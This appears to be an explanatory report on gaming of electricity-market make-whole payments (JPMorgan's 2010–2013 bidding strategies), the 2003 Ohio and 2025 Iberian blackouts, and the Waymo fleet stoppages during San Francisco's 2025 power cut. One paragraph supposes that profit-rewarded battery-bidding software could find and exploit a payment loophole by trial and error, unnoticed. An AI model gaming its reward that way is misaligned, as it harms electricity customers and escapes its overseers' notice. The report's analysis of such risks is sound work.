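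### Why some plants get extra money

At a demand of 600 MW, A and B together fall 50 MW short. The program has to turn on C, which can't produce less than 100 MW, so B drops back to 200 MW. The next MWh would still come from B, so the price stays at $35. Plant C earns $3,500 for power it bid at $5,000.

No other price solves this. Below $50, C's owner would rather shut it down. At $50 or more, B's owner would want to run it at its full 250 MW, and the three plants would produce at least 650 MW. William Hogan, a Harvard economist who works on electricity market design, explains in *Electricity Market Design Flaws and Market Manipulation* (2014) that the technology causes this problem, because plants with start-up costs and minimum outputs can lose money at market prices even when running them is the cheapest way to meet demand. Grid operators therefore add a make-whole payment, which gives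 C the missing $1,500.

Make-whole payments weaken the usual reason for honest bidding. A plant that earns the market price whatever it bids has little to gain from bidding above its costs, and might lose the sale. But a make-whole payment covers the plant's bid rather than its actual costs. If C bid $80 instead of $50, the program would still have to dispatch it, and the payment would rise from $1,500 to $4,500. California limited this by capping the lump sum for minimum output at twice the plant's estimated costs.

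### How to look cheap

JPMorgan acquired the rights to several gas-fired plants in Southern California when it bought the failing investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008. The plants dated from the 1950s and 1960s, and JPMorgan owed about $170 million a year in rent for them. Most were subleased until 2011 or later, so in January 2010 JPMorgan rented two other units, at Huntington Beach, partly to learn the market. These units cost about $45 per MWh to run at minimum output, while market prices averaged $30 to $35, so the dispatch software rarely selected them. They lost money for eight months.

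In September 2010 the traders changed their bids. Huntington Beach 3 could run at anything from 91 MW to about 225 MW. JPMorgan asked for $8,199 an hour for the first 91 MW, or about $90 per MWh, the most the cap allowed. For the other 134 MW it bid −$30, which amounted to offering to pay California to take the power. The average bid at full output was then

$$\frac{8{,}199 - 134 \times 30}{225} \approx \$19 \text{ per MWh}$$

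The bid was well below the market price, so the program often selected the unit for the next day. JPMorgan didn't have to pay anyone $30, because it received the market price for the power it sold.

On the day itself, JPMorgan offered to buy back the extra 134 MW at about 120 percent of the previous day's price. If the real-time price was below this offer, the program accepted it, and the unit dropped to its minimum output.

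California's make-whole formula included a factor for how much of the extra power a plant had actually delivered. When the factor was zero, the −$30 bids largely dropped out of the calculation, and JPMorgan could collect its full lump sum on top of the market revenue for the same power. Suppose the market price is $33 in both auctions. An hour would then look roughly like this:

| | Delivers everything it sold | Buys back the extra power |
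|---|---|---|
| Sale of 225 MWh the day before | $7,425 | $7,425 |
| Buyback of 134 MWh | 0 | −$4,422 |
| Make-whole payment | 0 | $8,199 |
| Fuel and operating costs | −$10,125 | −$4,100 |
| Profit before rent | −$2,700 | $7,102 |

JPMorgan would lose money if it delivered the cheap power and make money if it didn't. Even a formula that deducted market revenue properly would have left the bank about $4,100 in the second column, because the cap let it charge double its estimated costs.

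The real figures were similar. On 22 September 2010, the neighbouring unit earned $71,962 from the market and cost $106,567 to run. It also received $159,987 in make-whole payments, which turned a loss of $34,605 into a profit of $125,382. Over about six months, the two units lost $7.6 million at market rates, but $34.6 million in make-whole payments left them with a profit of $27 million. Both profits are before rent.

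The dispatch program minimized the total of the bids, as CAISO had designed it to, and JPMorgan's bids did have a low total. But CAISO calculated make-whole payments afterwards with a separate formula, so the program's objective left out much of what selecting these units would cost. The program therefore did not get CAISO the cheap power it wanted, and California's electricity customers paid the extra cost.

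### Turning the grid's constraints into income

FERC's investigators identified 12 strategies in all. These are some of the others:

| Where and when | What JPMorgan submitted | What the program did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, January 2011 | An offer to take any price every third hour, with bids of $73–98 per MWh in between | Kept the plants running in between, because they couldn't change output quickly enough | $73–98 for the hours in between |
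| California, April–June 2011 | −$30 late in the evening, then $999 from midnight to 2 a.m. | Accepted the evening bids before the next day's bids arrived, then had to let the plants slow down gradually | $999 when the market price was about $12 |
| Michigan, October 2010 | A minimum run of 4 hours, raised to 20 after the plant had won the last 4 hours of a day | Would have kept the plant on for 16 more hours, 14 of them at $1,000 | About $2.5 million for $123,000 of gas, if a MISO employee hadn't intervened |
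| Michigan, February 2011 | Bids alternating between about $10 and as much as $178 | Kept the plant running through the expensive hours | A loss of $139,000, because MISO's system blocked make-whole payments for those hours |
| California, 2012 | −$30 for the three hours before midnight, then high bids, from plants with a 24-hour minimum run | Often kept the plants on for 21 hours of the next day | Twice the estimated running costs for those hours |

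All of these bids exploited physical constraints. A plant can't slow down instantly, so the program has to keep it running for a while, whatever the price. The constraint protects the equipment, but it also let JPMorgan set its own price for the hours when the program had to keep the plant running. In October 2010 JPMorgan also rewrote the constraint. Its compliance staff wrote in an email that a 20-hour minimum run was inconsistent with the plant's design and broke MISO's rules.

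The Michigan case also included two defences that worked. An employee overrode an absurd schedule, and the payment system made no make-whole payments for hours when a plant was only changing its output.

### How the monitors caught on

US grid operators have market monitors who look for gaming and for flaws in the rules. They can compare everyone's bids and payments, while a plant owner knows market prices and its own results but not what rivals bid that day. According to Electricity Forum's *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers*, CAISO detected the bidding in January 2011, about four months after it began.

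When the monitor called in March and April, the traders said they wanted the program to select their units and wanted to respond to real-time prices. They didn't mention make-whole payments. The monitor asked why they bid −$30 instead of agreeing to accept any price, which would have made selection more certain. They replied that accepting any price might pay too little, but didn't say that it would have disqualified them from make-whole payments. JPMorgan didn't hand over its traders' daily profit estimates until October, and CAISO fined it $486,000 for the delay.

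On 25 March 2011, CAISO asked FERC to let it close the loophole. By early April, JPMorgan was using the midnight bids. From 1 April to 18 June, it took in about $49 million from the market, special dispatch orders and make-whole payments, and spent about $29 million on fuel and operations. The difference, about $20 million in eleven weeks, was a faster rate of earnings than JPMorgan had made from the two Huntington Beach units under the original strategy, though by then it controlled more plants.

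CAISO and MISO made four emergency rule changes in 2011 and 2012 to stop JPMorgan's bidding, each effective the day they filed it, and CAISO rushed through a fifth. From July 2011 JPMorgan based its bids on its costs "while it assessed alternative bid strategies", according to the agreed facts. It began using new strategies in March 2012. FERC says ten of the 12 strategies started while it was investigating.

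In July 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and give up $125 million in profits, nearly all of it for California's customers. FERC had also suspended the bank's right to sell power at market rates for six months. A JPMorgan spokesman said the settlement would have no material impact on earnings, and one consumer advocate called it "a very small fine", according to the Los Angeles Times' *JPMorgan settles energy market rigging case for $410 million*.

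### Is an exploitable rule the designer's fault?

A JPMorgan spokeswoman said the bank had followed the law, FERC's rules and the market rules (World Socialist Web Site, 2012). Some lawyers thought this was a strong argument. JD Supra's *FERC Approves Enforcement Settlement Regarding California Bidding Practices* notes that the bids appeared consistent with California's rules and that JPMorgan was using "entirely objective" formulas. FERC replied that manipulation doesn't require breaking a specific rule, because nobody can list every possible trick in advance. But it also found that the false minimum run times in Michigan broke a specific rule.

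Hogan makes the best case against punishing traders for using bad rules. He wrote about Powhatan Energy Fund, not JPMorgan, and Powhatan paid for part of the work. His past and present clients also include a JPMorgan energy subsidiary. PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern US, collected more for power lost in its lines than the losses cost, and shared part of the surplus with traders according to how much they traded. FERC had warned in writing that such a rule could lead people to trade just to collect the money, but then approved it. Powhatan made offsetting pairs of trades and collected the payments. Hogan calls this a failure by the market's designer and by FERC, since these markets are designed on the assumption that everybody maximizes profit.

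This defence is much weaker for JPMorgan. Hogan himself says traders can't be free of all responsibility, and that plants receiving make-whole payments aren't manipulating the market if their bids reflect costs. JPMorgan's bids in California ranged from −$30 to $1,000 per MWh, while its Huntington Beach units cost about $45 per MWh to run. Hogan also proposes a safe harbour for traders who report a suspected flaw before using it. Powhatan says its trader stopped when the monitor objected, whereas JPMorgan gave the monitor an incomplete explanation and moved on to the next strategy.

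Still, CAISO wrote a faulty formula, even if JPMorgan was to blame for exploiting it. RTO Insider reported in 2016 that FERC's enforcement staff had argued that market flaws were irrelevant in a later California case, against the trading firm ETRACOM. Such flaws may be irrelevant to whether a trader is guilty, but they matter a great deal for preventing similar cases.

### Batteries and customers who promise to use less

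CAISO has since repeated part of the mistake by extending make-whole payments to batteries, which lack some of the features that made the payments necessary for gas plants. According to Energy-Storage.news' *CAISO monitoring for ‘detrimental market behaviour’ in BESS Bid Cost Recovery process* (2025), batteries received about $18 million of these payments in the 2024 real-time market, roughly 11 percent of the total. Ali Karimian of GridBeyond, a company that optimizes how energy assets trade, told the outlet that CAISO's monitor had found owners shaping their bids to trigger payments unfairly.

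Suppose a battery sells 100 MWh for the next evening at $50 per MWh but is empty when the time comes. Its owner has to buy the power back at the real-time price, say $200 per MWh, and loses $15,000. If a make-whole payment covers the loss, the owner has little reason to save charge for an hour when power is valuable. CAISO's *Storage Design and Modeling* (2025), a presentation by the monitor, criticizes the rules for shielding batteries from real-time prices in this way.

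CAISO changed the formula in December 2024 to limit which bids count. The monitor said in June 2025 that the change was not enough, because batteries would still receive compensation for lost revenue. It recommended ending make-whole payments for batteries in the day-ahead market and most of those in the real-time market. CalCCA, an association of California power buyers, supported the aim of the 2024 change in its *Comments on Issue paper and straw proposal* but said that CAISO was moving too fast to work out which payments were justified.

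Software that bids on behalf of batteries could make fraud much harder to prove. FERC's rule against manipulation requires intent, and in JPMorgan's case investigators had a presentation praising a strategy that "capture[d]" make-whole revenue. A bidding program rewarded for profit could find a similar loophole by trial and error, without anyone writing down a plan or even noticing. CAISO could still repair the formula.

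Demand response, which pays customers to cut their electricity use, can be exploited in a different way because the operator has to estimate how much a customer would otherwise have used. A factory that was going to close for a holiday anyway could sell its closure as a reduction, and a dishonest one could sell cuts it never intends to make. Hogan adds that a customer who switches to a diesel generator can profit twice without using any less electricity, by avoiding the price of grid power and by collecting a payment for a reduction.

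In October 2026 FERC approved tougher penalties for demand-side resources that don't perform in MISO's market (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves tougher MISO penalties for nonperforming demand-side resources*). These penalties don't depend on intent, which is an advantage. But two FERC commissioners urged people to watch whether the penalties also drive out resources that perform well.

### Data, quick repairs and repayment

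Power markets have a monitor who can examine the controller's data without relying on participants to collect it. Uber's drivers and Amazon's warehouse workers have no such monitor. Binns and colleagues had to piece together part of Uber's pricing from data that drivers had requested. California's monitor already had the bids and payments, and had to press JPMorgan only for its internal records.

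The authority to change rules from the day of filing also prevented a good deal of harm, since waiting for FERC's approval would have given JPMorgan weeks or months more to use each loophole. But JPMorgan could still look for a new loophole after each repair, so recovering the money matters too, and that doesn't always require proof of fraud. CAISO recalculated past make-whole payments with a corrected formula and expected to recover $52 million from the companies it had overpaid, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants CAISO's Request for Declaratory Order* (2013).

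Taking back profits is a weak deterrent by itself, because a trader who gets caught only ends up where they started. The penalty brought JPMorgan's total bill to $410 million. If its gain was the $125 million it gave up, a bill that size makes the scheme unprofitable on average once the chance of getting caught exceeds about 30 percent. The gain may have been larger. The Los Angeles Times' *JPMorgan case shows why energy trading schemes are chronic problem* put the possible cost to California customers in 2010 and 2011 at up to $200 million, and a gain of that size would raise the threshold to nearly 50 percent.

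FERC's power to impose such penalties has become less certain. The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in SEC v. Jarkesy strengthened the argument that regulators can't pursue fraud penalties before in-house judges. A&O Shearman's *Energy Company Settles Long-Running Dispute With FERC After Jarkesy Decision* (2025) describes a natural gas manipulation case that FERC opened in 2016 and settled only in January 2025, after the ruling had strengthened the company's defence. If FERC has to take more cases to ordinary courts, it becomes more valuable to fix a payment formula before anyone exploits it.

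Grid operators need checking too, since they can override the market program. During Winter Storm Fern, PJM scheduled gas plants in advance. The utility Monongahela Power argues that this may have broken PJM's rules, and wants to recoup $145 million. *PJM urges FERC to dismiss Mon Power ‘fishing expedition’* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM calls the complaint a "fishing expedition" and has asked FERC to dismiss it. Whether or not the complaint has merit, the utility can take it to FERC, a regulator that doesn't own the controller.

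## The blackouts of 2003 and 2025: when grid operators lost sight or control

The market programs that choose power plants by cost rely on data about which plants and lines are working. When the data are wrong, or a plant doesn't operate as it should, people in a control room have to notice and correct the problem. In Ohio in 2003, they didn't notice for more than an hour. In Spain in 2025, they had less than 90 seconds and no controls fast enough to use in that time. Each blackout cut off power to about 50 million people. No grid company wants a blackout, so in both cases the operator failed to meet its own goals.

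### What a control room does

Grids store very little electricity, so output has to match demand at every moment. Automatic controls handle most of this by adjusting plants when the frequency of the current drifts. Operators watch for overloaded lines and abnormal voltages, and prepare for the next failure. *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report on the 2003 blackout, describes the operators' tools in detail.

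Sensors report voltages, power flows and switch positions, some every few seconds. They don't cover the whole grid, and some readings are wrong. A program called a state estimator therefore looks for the set of voltages $x$ that best fits all the readings. In its standard form, it solves

$$\min_x \sum_i \frac{(z_i - h_i(x))^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

Here $z_i$ is what sensor $i$ reads, $h_i(x)$ is what it should read if the voltages are $x$, and $\sigma_i$ is its typical error, so unreliable sensors count for less.

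The function $h_i$ depends on which lines are connected. Suppose two identical lines together carry 100 MW to a town, 50 MW each. If one line fails but the model still lists it as connected, the sensors read 100 MW and 0 MW, and no choice of voltages comes close to fitting both readings. The program then reports a large error or finds no solution.

Another program uses the estimate to simulate the loss of each important line or plant in turn. The grid has to survive the loss of any one of them, a rule called N-1. For power lines, it requires

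$$|f_\ell^{(k)}| \le F_\ell \quad \text{for every line } \ell \text{ and every single failure } k$$

where $f_\ell^{(k)}$ is the flow on line $\ell$ after element $k$ fails, and $F_\ell$ is the line's emergency limit.

Suppose three lines feed a city, and each can carry 100 MW in an emergency. Together they may carry 200 MW, because if one fails, the other two can carry 100 MW each. Once one has failed, the rule allows only 100 MW in total, since another might fail next. Under the North American rules of 2003, staff had 30 minutes to get back within the limit. They could order plants inside the city to produce more or, as a last resort, cut off some customers. To do either, they had to know that the line had failed.

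Grid operators rely on alarms because nobody can watch thousands of readings at once. The software sounds an alarm when a switch changes position or a reading passes a limit, and the operators then act, often by phone. On the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, for example, an operator in Ohio called nine power plants in 15 minutes to ask for help with sagging voltages.

### Ohio, 14 August 2003

FirstEnergy, a utility, ran the grid in northern Ohio. MISO, the Midwest's grid operator, oversaw that grid and 36 other local ones. Both organizations lost important tools early that afternoon.

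At 12:15, MISO's state estimator produced a poor fit because its model listed a failed line as working. To fix the model, an analyst switched off the timer that ran the program every five minutes. He corrected the model by about 13:00 but forgot to switch the timer back on before going to lunch. MISO noticed at about 14:40, but the program couldn't find a solution because another line had failed in southern Ohio and the model didn't include that failure either. A MISO employee mistakenly said the line was in service. MISO successfully simulated further failures at 13:07, but not again until 15:41.

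FirstEnergy's alarms had stopped at 14:14.

| Time | On the grid | In the control rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 13:31 | The Eastlake 5 plant shuts down | FirstEnergy doesn't check whether the grid could survive another loss |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line disconnects briefly | The neighbouring utility, AEP, calls to ask about it, but FirstEnergy has seen nothing |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line fails | Neither FirstEnergy nor MISO notices |
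| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line fails | MISO calls four minutes later to warn about what would happen if this line failed |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton fails for good | A FirstEnergy employee tells IT staff that nothing is updating |
| 15:45 | Smaller lines are overloading and failing | The shift supervisor tells his manager that they seem to be losing the system |
| 16:06 | The Sammis–Star line fails | The blackout can no longer be stopped |

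The first three large lines to fail did so because they touched trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. All three were within their emergency limits, and Harding–Chamberlin was carrying only 44 percent of its limit. The grid met the N-1 standard until 15:05. The investigators simulated more than 800 possible failures at that moment, and none would have overloaded a line. After Harding–Chamberlin failed, FirstEnergy had 30 minutes to make the grid safe again, but Hanna–Juniper failed after 26.

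MISO had received the switch data for Harding–Chamberlin, but its software displayed the data as changes in individual switches and didn't connect them to a failed line. As a result, MISO learned of the failure only that evening, from its logs.

FirstEnergy's staff also got repeated warnings by phone. AEP called again at 15:19 to confirm the earlier fault, and a FirstEnergy employee replied that there had been no alarms, so he saw no problem. The Perry nuclear plant called three times in ten minutes about wild voltages. "I don't know how much longer we're going to survive," its operator said at 15:42. FirstEnergy's staff still concluded that the trouble was on somebody else's grid, taking the lack of alarms as evidence against the callers' reports.

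At 15:56, PJM, which monitored AEP's grid, warned that the Sammis–Star line was above its emergency limit. FirstEnergy couldn't confirm this. Investigators later found that FirstEnergy used a limit of 1,310 megavolt-amperes, while PJM and MISO used 1,076, so FirstEnergy could consider a flow acceptable when the other two considered it an emergency.

FirstEnergy could still have prevented the wider blackout by cutting 1,500 MW of demand, about an eighth of its total, around Cleveland and Akron before 16:06. It had no automatic system to do this, and its staff didn't try. The Sammis–Star line then disconnected because its protective relay responded to the heavy current and low voltage as if there were a short circuit. Power surged onto other lines, and many of their relays reacted the same way. Within about seven minutes, more than 500 generating units had shut down.

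The 2003 blackout covered parts of eight US states and Ontario, and some areas had no power for four days. Estimates of the cost in the US range from $4 billion to $10 billion. FirstEnergy had failed to trim the trees near its power lines, but most of the people harmed by the blackout had no connection to the company and could not have seen the danger.

### Why the alarms stopped

FirstEnergy's alarm software, made by GE Energy, had a race condition, an error that occurs only when two processes happen to run in an unlucky order. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), two processes wrote to the same memory at once. The corrupted data sent the alarm program into an endless loop.

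New events piled up behind the stuck program, and its server failed at 14:41. The backup server took over the program in its stuck state and failed 13 minutes later. With both servers down, some screens took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three.

The servers automatically paged FirstEnergy's IT staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08. Their checks showed everything running, but the alarms were still frozen. The staff didn't ask the control room whether alarms were coming through, and nobody there told them about the problem until 15:42.

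GE needed about eight weeks to find the bug, which could occur only within a window of milliseconds. The company said the software had run for more than three million hours without triggering it, and that more testing might not have helped. Even if that is true, FirstEnergy could have noticed the bug's effects without finding the bug, but its system had no alarm for a failure of the alarms. If the software had sent a test alarm every minute, the staff would have known within minutes that something was wrong.

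Before the final investigation came out, GE Energy (2004) disputed that its software had caused the blackout and said that staff had access to accurate information. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force partly supports this, since the rest of the system kept collecting valid data. But the staff would have had to search through many screens by hand to use that data, and they had no reason to do so.

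FirstEnergy also had planning problems that better alarms would not have fixed. In May 2003, AEP showed the company a study in which nine pairs of failures would probably cause voltage to collapse across northeast Ohio. The investigators found no sign that FirstEnergy had included these risks in its plans or its instructions to staff.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

Voltages sagged in Ohio as lines failed, but rose too high in Spain. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the part of an alternating current's energy that sustains electric and magnetic fields instead of doing work. Too little reactive power makes the voltage fall, and too much makes it rise. Heavily loaded lines consume reactive power, while lightly loaded ones produce it. Reactive power doesn't travel far, so something nearby has to absorb any surplus.

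Spain had three main ways to absorb reactive power. Conventional plants, such as gas and nuclear plants, had to adjust how much they absorbed to match a reference value. Most wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to the power they were producing. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, also had shunt reactors, large coils that its staff switched on and off by hand.

The fixed proportion turned out to be dangerous. If a plant produces $P$ megawatts, it absorbs

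$$Q = kP$$

whatever the voltage is. Suppose $k$ is 0.2. When such plants cut their output by 500 MW, they stop absorbing 100 units of reactive power, and the voltage rises. A plant in voltage-control mode would instead absorb more as the voltage rose.

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to conduct the official investigation. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) presents the panel's findings, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* covers them with more detail on the timing.

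Between 12:03 and 12:22, power swung back and forth across the grid in two episodes. Staff in Spain and France calmed the swings by reducing Spain's exports and reconnecting some lines, but this left lines more lightly loaded, so they produced more reactive power. Voltages had sometimes been low during the swings, and the staff had disconnected some of the reactors. When voltages began to climb at 12:32, only about 58 percent of the reactor capacity was connected.

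| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages start to rise, and large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several regions begin to disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
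| 12:33:21 | The ordinary power lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Each plant that disconnected to protect itself also stopped absorbing reactive power. This raised the voltage for the remaining plants, and more of them disconnected. Small rooftop solar systems, which Red Eléctrica could not see or control, apparently disconnected too.

Both countries had automatic systems that worked as designed, but they were designed to cut off customers when the grid ran short of generation. Cutting demand would probably have saved the grid in Ohio. In Spain, it did not remove the excess voltage and may have added to it by reducing the load on the lines.

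The 2025 blackout cut off all electricity demand in Spain (25,638 MW) and Portugal (5,900 MW), according to Digital Substation. Power took up to 16 hours to return in Spain and up to 12 in Portugal. Trains, phone networks and traffic lights also failed. A later power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights and brought robotaxis to a halt.

### Who should have held the voltage down?

Red Eléctrica says it doesn't choose Spain's mix of power plants. Plant owners bid into a market, and Red Eléctrica then adjusts the schedule so that the plants needed to keep the grid stable are running. In its June 2025 account, Red Eléctrica (2025) says it did the calculations for this properly and scheduled enough plants, assuming that all of them would meet their obligations. It blames conventional plants for not absorbing the reactive power they were required to absorb, and other plants for disconnecting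 while voltages were still within the legal range.

The Spanish government agreed that some plants had disconnected too early. But it also found that the grid had too little capacity to control voltage and that planning had failed (Giorgi, 2025, *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout*). The government and Red Eléctrica therefore disagree mainly about whether the schedule would have been enough if every plant had performed as required.

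The panel's evidence supports both of them to some extent. Several large conventional plants matched the reference value less than the required 75 percent of the time, although ENTSO-E notes that some may have had exemptions. Some plants had also set their protective equipment to disconnect below the legal threshold, or without any delay. However, the panel's simulations show that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

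The plants' owners can reasonably point to the rules in their defence. The rules didn't specify how quickly a conventional plant had to respond when voltage changed, and a plant that fell short faced no penalty. The 75 percent requirement also did little to ensure that a plant would respond when needed. If it applied to a single day, a plant could comply while missing its target for six hours, and this collapse took about a minute and a half. Wind and solar plants ran in fixed-proportion mode because Spanish regulations provided for it. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, by the British energy research centre UKERC, lists the failure to require voltage control from them among the main mistakes.

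Spain's voltage limits also left little margin. Most of Europe runs this type of line at no more than 420 kilovolts, but Spain allowed temporary rises to 435. Some plants only had to stay connected up to 435 kilovolts, so they could disconnect just as the grid reached its permitted maximum.

Red Eléctrica also argues that events went far beyond the N-1 rule. This is true but a weak excuse. N-1 is most useful when failures are independent, and here the same rising voltage pushed one plant after another off the grid. After the 2003 blackout, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force had already warned that multiple failures in one area are likely to be connected, and that planners should anticipate them. There had been local warnings too. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, says that Spain had repeatedly exceeded its voltage limits and that plants and customers had often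 disconnected as a result, which it regards as a symptom of a systemic problem.

The panel says its report doesn't assign liability, but pv magazine reads it as spreading responsibility among Red Eléctrica, the power plants and the regulations. Red Eléctrica and the Spanish regulator had experts on the panel and no power company did, which is a reason for some caution about findings against the plants. But the panel had serious difficulty getting good data from several Spanish generating companies and local networks, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*.

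The blackout also set off an argument about renewable energy. The Spanish government rejected claims that relying on it had exposed the grid to a blackout (Euronews, 2026), and the evidence mostly supports the government. Wind and solar plants did contribute to the voltage rise, but largely because of how the rules required them to operate. In the panel's simulations, more inertia, the resistance to frequency changes that heavy spinning machinery provides, would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with Europe. This counts against the common argument that Spain needed more conventional plants for their inertia.

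### Sight and control

After losing its first large line, FirstEnergy had an hour in which it could still have prevented the blackout, but it lacked an accurate picture of its grid. In Spain, the staff could see the voltage rising, but they had only 57 seconds before the first big disconnection and 22 more before the grid started to separate from the rest of Europe. Connecting the remaining reactors by hand took longer than that.

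Red Eléctrica's picture of its grid was wrong too, which somewhat weakens the contrast. MISO's model in 2003 included a line that had failed, and Red Eléctrica's plan in 2025 included reactive power absorption that plants didn't deliver. According to pv magazine, Red Eléctrica's staff had no live display of the gap between what the grid needed and what the plants were supplying. A state estimator works out what the grid is doing now, but an N-1 check also depends on assumptions about what each plant will do next, so it can pass a grid that is about to fail if those assumptions are false.

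### What changed afterwards

In 2003, the standards for running the North American grid were voluntary. The industry body that wrote them, the North American Electric Reliability Council, relied on peer pressure to enforce them, and it had no standard for trimming trees near power lines. FirstEnergy's trimming was about average for the industry. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force made 46 recommendations and said the most important was for Congress to make the standards mandatory and enforceable. Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005.

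Another recommendation was to protect staff from liability or retaliation if they cut off customers under approved guidelines. An operator who blacks out part of Cleveland to save the rest of the grid will get complaints immediately, and can't easily prove afterwards that a larger blackout would have happened otherwise. Without that protection, an unsure operator has good reason to wait.

The European panel recommends switching renewable plants to voltage control wherever possible, connecting reactors automatically, and applying the 420-kilovolt limit in Spain. It also wants grid operators to check plants' protective settings and investigate every unexpected disconnection, even on an ordinary day. These measures are sensible, and most would cost little compared with a national blackout. ENTSO-E says the technology already exists.

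But the panel's recommendations are voluntary, and it has no mandate to monitor whether anyone follows them. Power Magazine notes that the causes closely resembled those of a 2024 incident in southeast Europe, which had already led to recommendations about voltage. The panel therefore urges national regulators to use payments and penalties to make companies comply. This would address the weakest part of Spain's system, which was that plants could fail to provide a service the grid depended on without penalty.

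### How much to automate

Grids already automate actions that must happen within seconds. Relays disconnect lines, plants adjust their own voltage, and emergency systems cut off customers without human approval. State estimators and N-1 checks only inform operators, who decide what to do. The Spanish blackout is a strong argument for automating the switching of shunt reactors too, because staff could not have switched them in time, however well trained they were.

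A controller that connects a reactor when voltage passes a threshold doesn't require machine learning. It is simple enough for engineers to test over its whole range, although many such controllers acting at once could still cause new swings. Learned controllers would be more useful for harder problems, such as choosing which of many lines to switch or which plants to adjust, but they would also be harder to trust in an emergency. Spain's blackout was the first of its kind in Europe, so a model trained on earlier European records would have had no examples of one to learn from.

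An operator could have a learned controller propose actions and let the N-1 program reject any that would leave the grid unsafe. This would guard well against bad proposals, but both programs would probably rely on the same data. In Ohio, MISO's check would have used a model that still included a line that had failed. In Spain, the check would have used a schedule that assumed every plant would comply. An operator would therefore need to continuously compare what plants deliver with what they are required to deliver, and have the controller hand over to a simpler fallback when the two diverge.

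## Waymo and Baidu: robotaxi fleets that stopped all at once

When the voltage rose in Spain, power plants disconnected to protect themselves, which made things worse for the remaining plants. A robotaxi protects itself by stopping. One stopped car is a nuisance, but a hundred can block a city's main roads. This happened to Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, in Wuhan on 31 March 2026.

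### What the car decides and what the company decides

The software in a Waymo car steers, brakes and decides when to enter a junction. The company sends cars to riders, can suspend the service, and installs software updates across the fleet. It also runs remote assistance, in which people respond to requests for information from driverless cars. According to Waymo (2024), the car's software stays in control while it waits for a response, doesn't rely on the response alone, and resolves the vast majority of confusing situations without one.

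Waymo said in February 2026 that about 70 of these agents were on duty worldwide at any time for its 3,000 cars, which drive more than four million miles a week. That is about 340 miles of driving per agent per hour, which is feasible only if cars rarely need help and seldom need it at the same time. About half the agents work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Only a special team in the US could move a stopped car, as The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports. Baidu's staff can drive its cars remotely, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes.

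When a car can't work out what to do, it halts and waits, a fallback called a safe stop. How safe this is depends on where the car halts. Under the industry standard for automated cars, a level 4 car needs no human to step in, a level 3 car may ask a person to take over, and a level 2 car needs a person watching the road throughout. Waymo describes its service as fully autonomous, which means level 4. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, says that a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs at level 3. He wants the standard to set a minimum for what counts as a safe state. The Carnegie Mellon engineer Philip Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, suggests that Waymo's cars may even drop to level 2 during the tens of seconds they wait for an agent.

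### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. At some dark lights, though, the car sends an agent a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer.

Two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, cover what happened next. Waymo (2026) submitted one, and SFMTA submitted the other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), on behalf of itself and the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

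| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights fail |
| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew at the substation finds a Waymo car blocking traffic, and firefighters have to move it |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests to agents rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
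| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher asks Waymo to move a car blocking a street near a fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | Reports to the city about robotaxis peak |

The city had no direct way to stop or move the fleet. It could send "avoid the area" messages or call Waymo's hotline for first responders. It sent two such messages for the fire near the blocked street. Emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes. Eventually the mayor contacted Waymo directly.

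Waymo had already seen the hotline fail. One afternoon in June 2025, dispatchers called it five times without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

Firefighters and police can also move a car themselves. During a shooting in Austin in March 2026, an officer got into a Waymo car after about 30 seconds and drove it into a garage. The whole episode took less than three minutes by Waymo's count, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). But the officer was in contact with Waymo at the time.

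### Counting stops

California counts a "stoppage event" when a robotaxi is stopped for at least two minutes and can't proceed without outside help. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the blackout area at some point, and they had 1,593 stoppage events, an average of nearly two per car. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, confused events with cars when it wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled.

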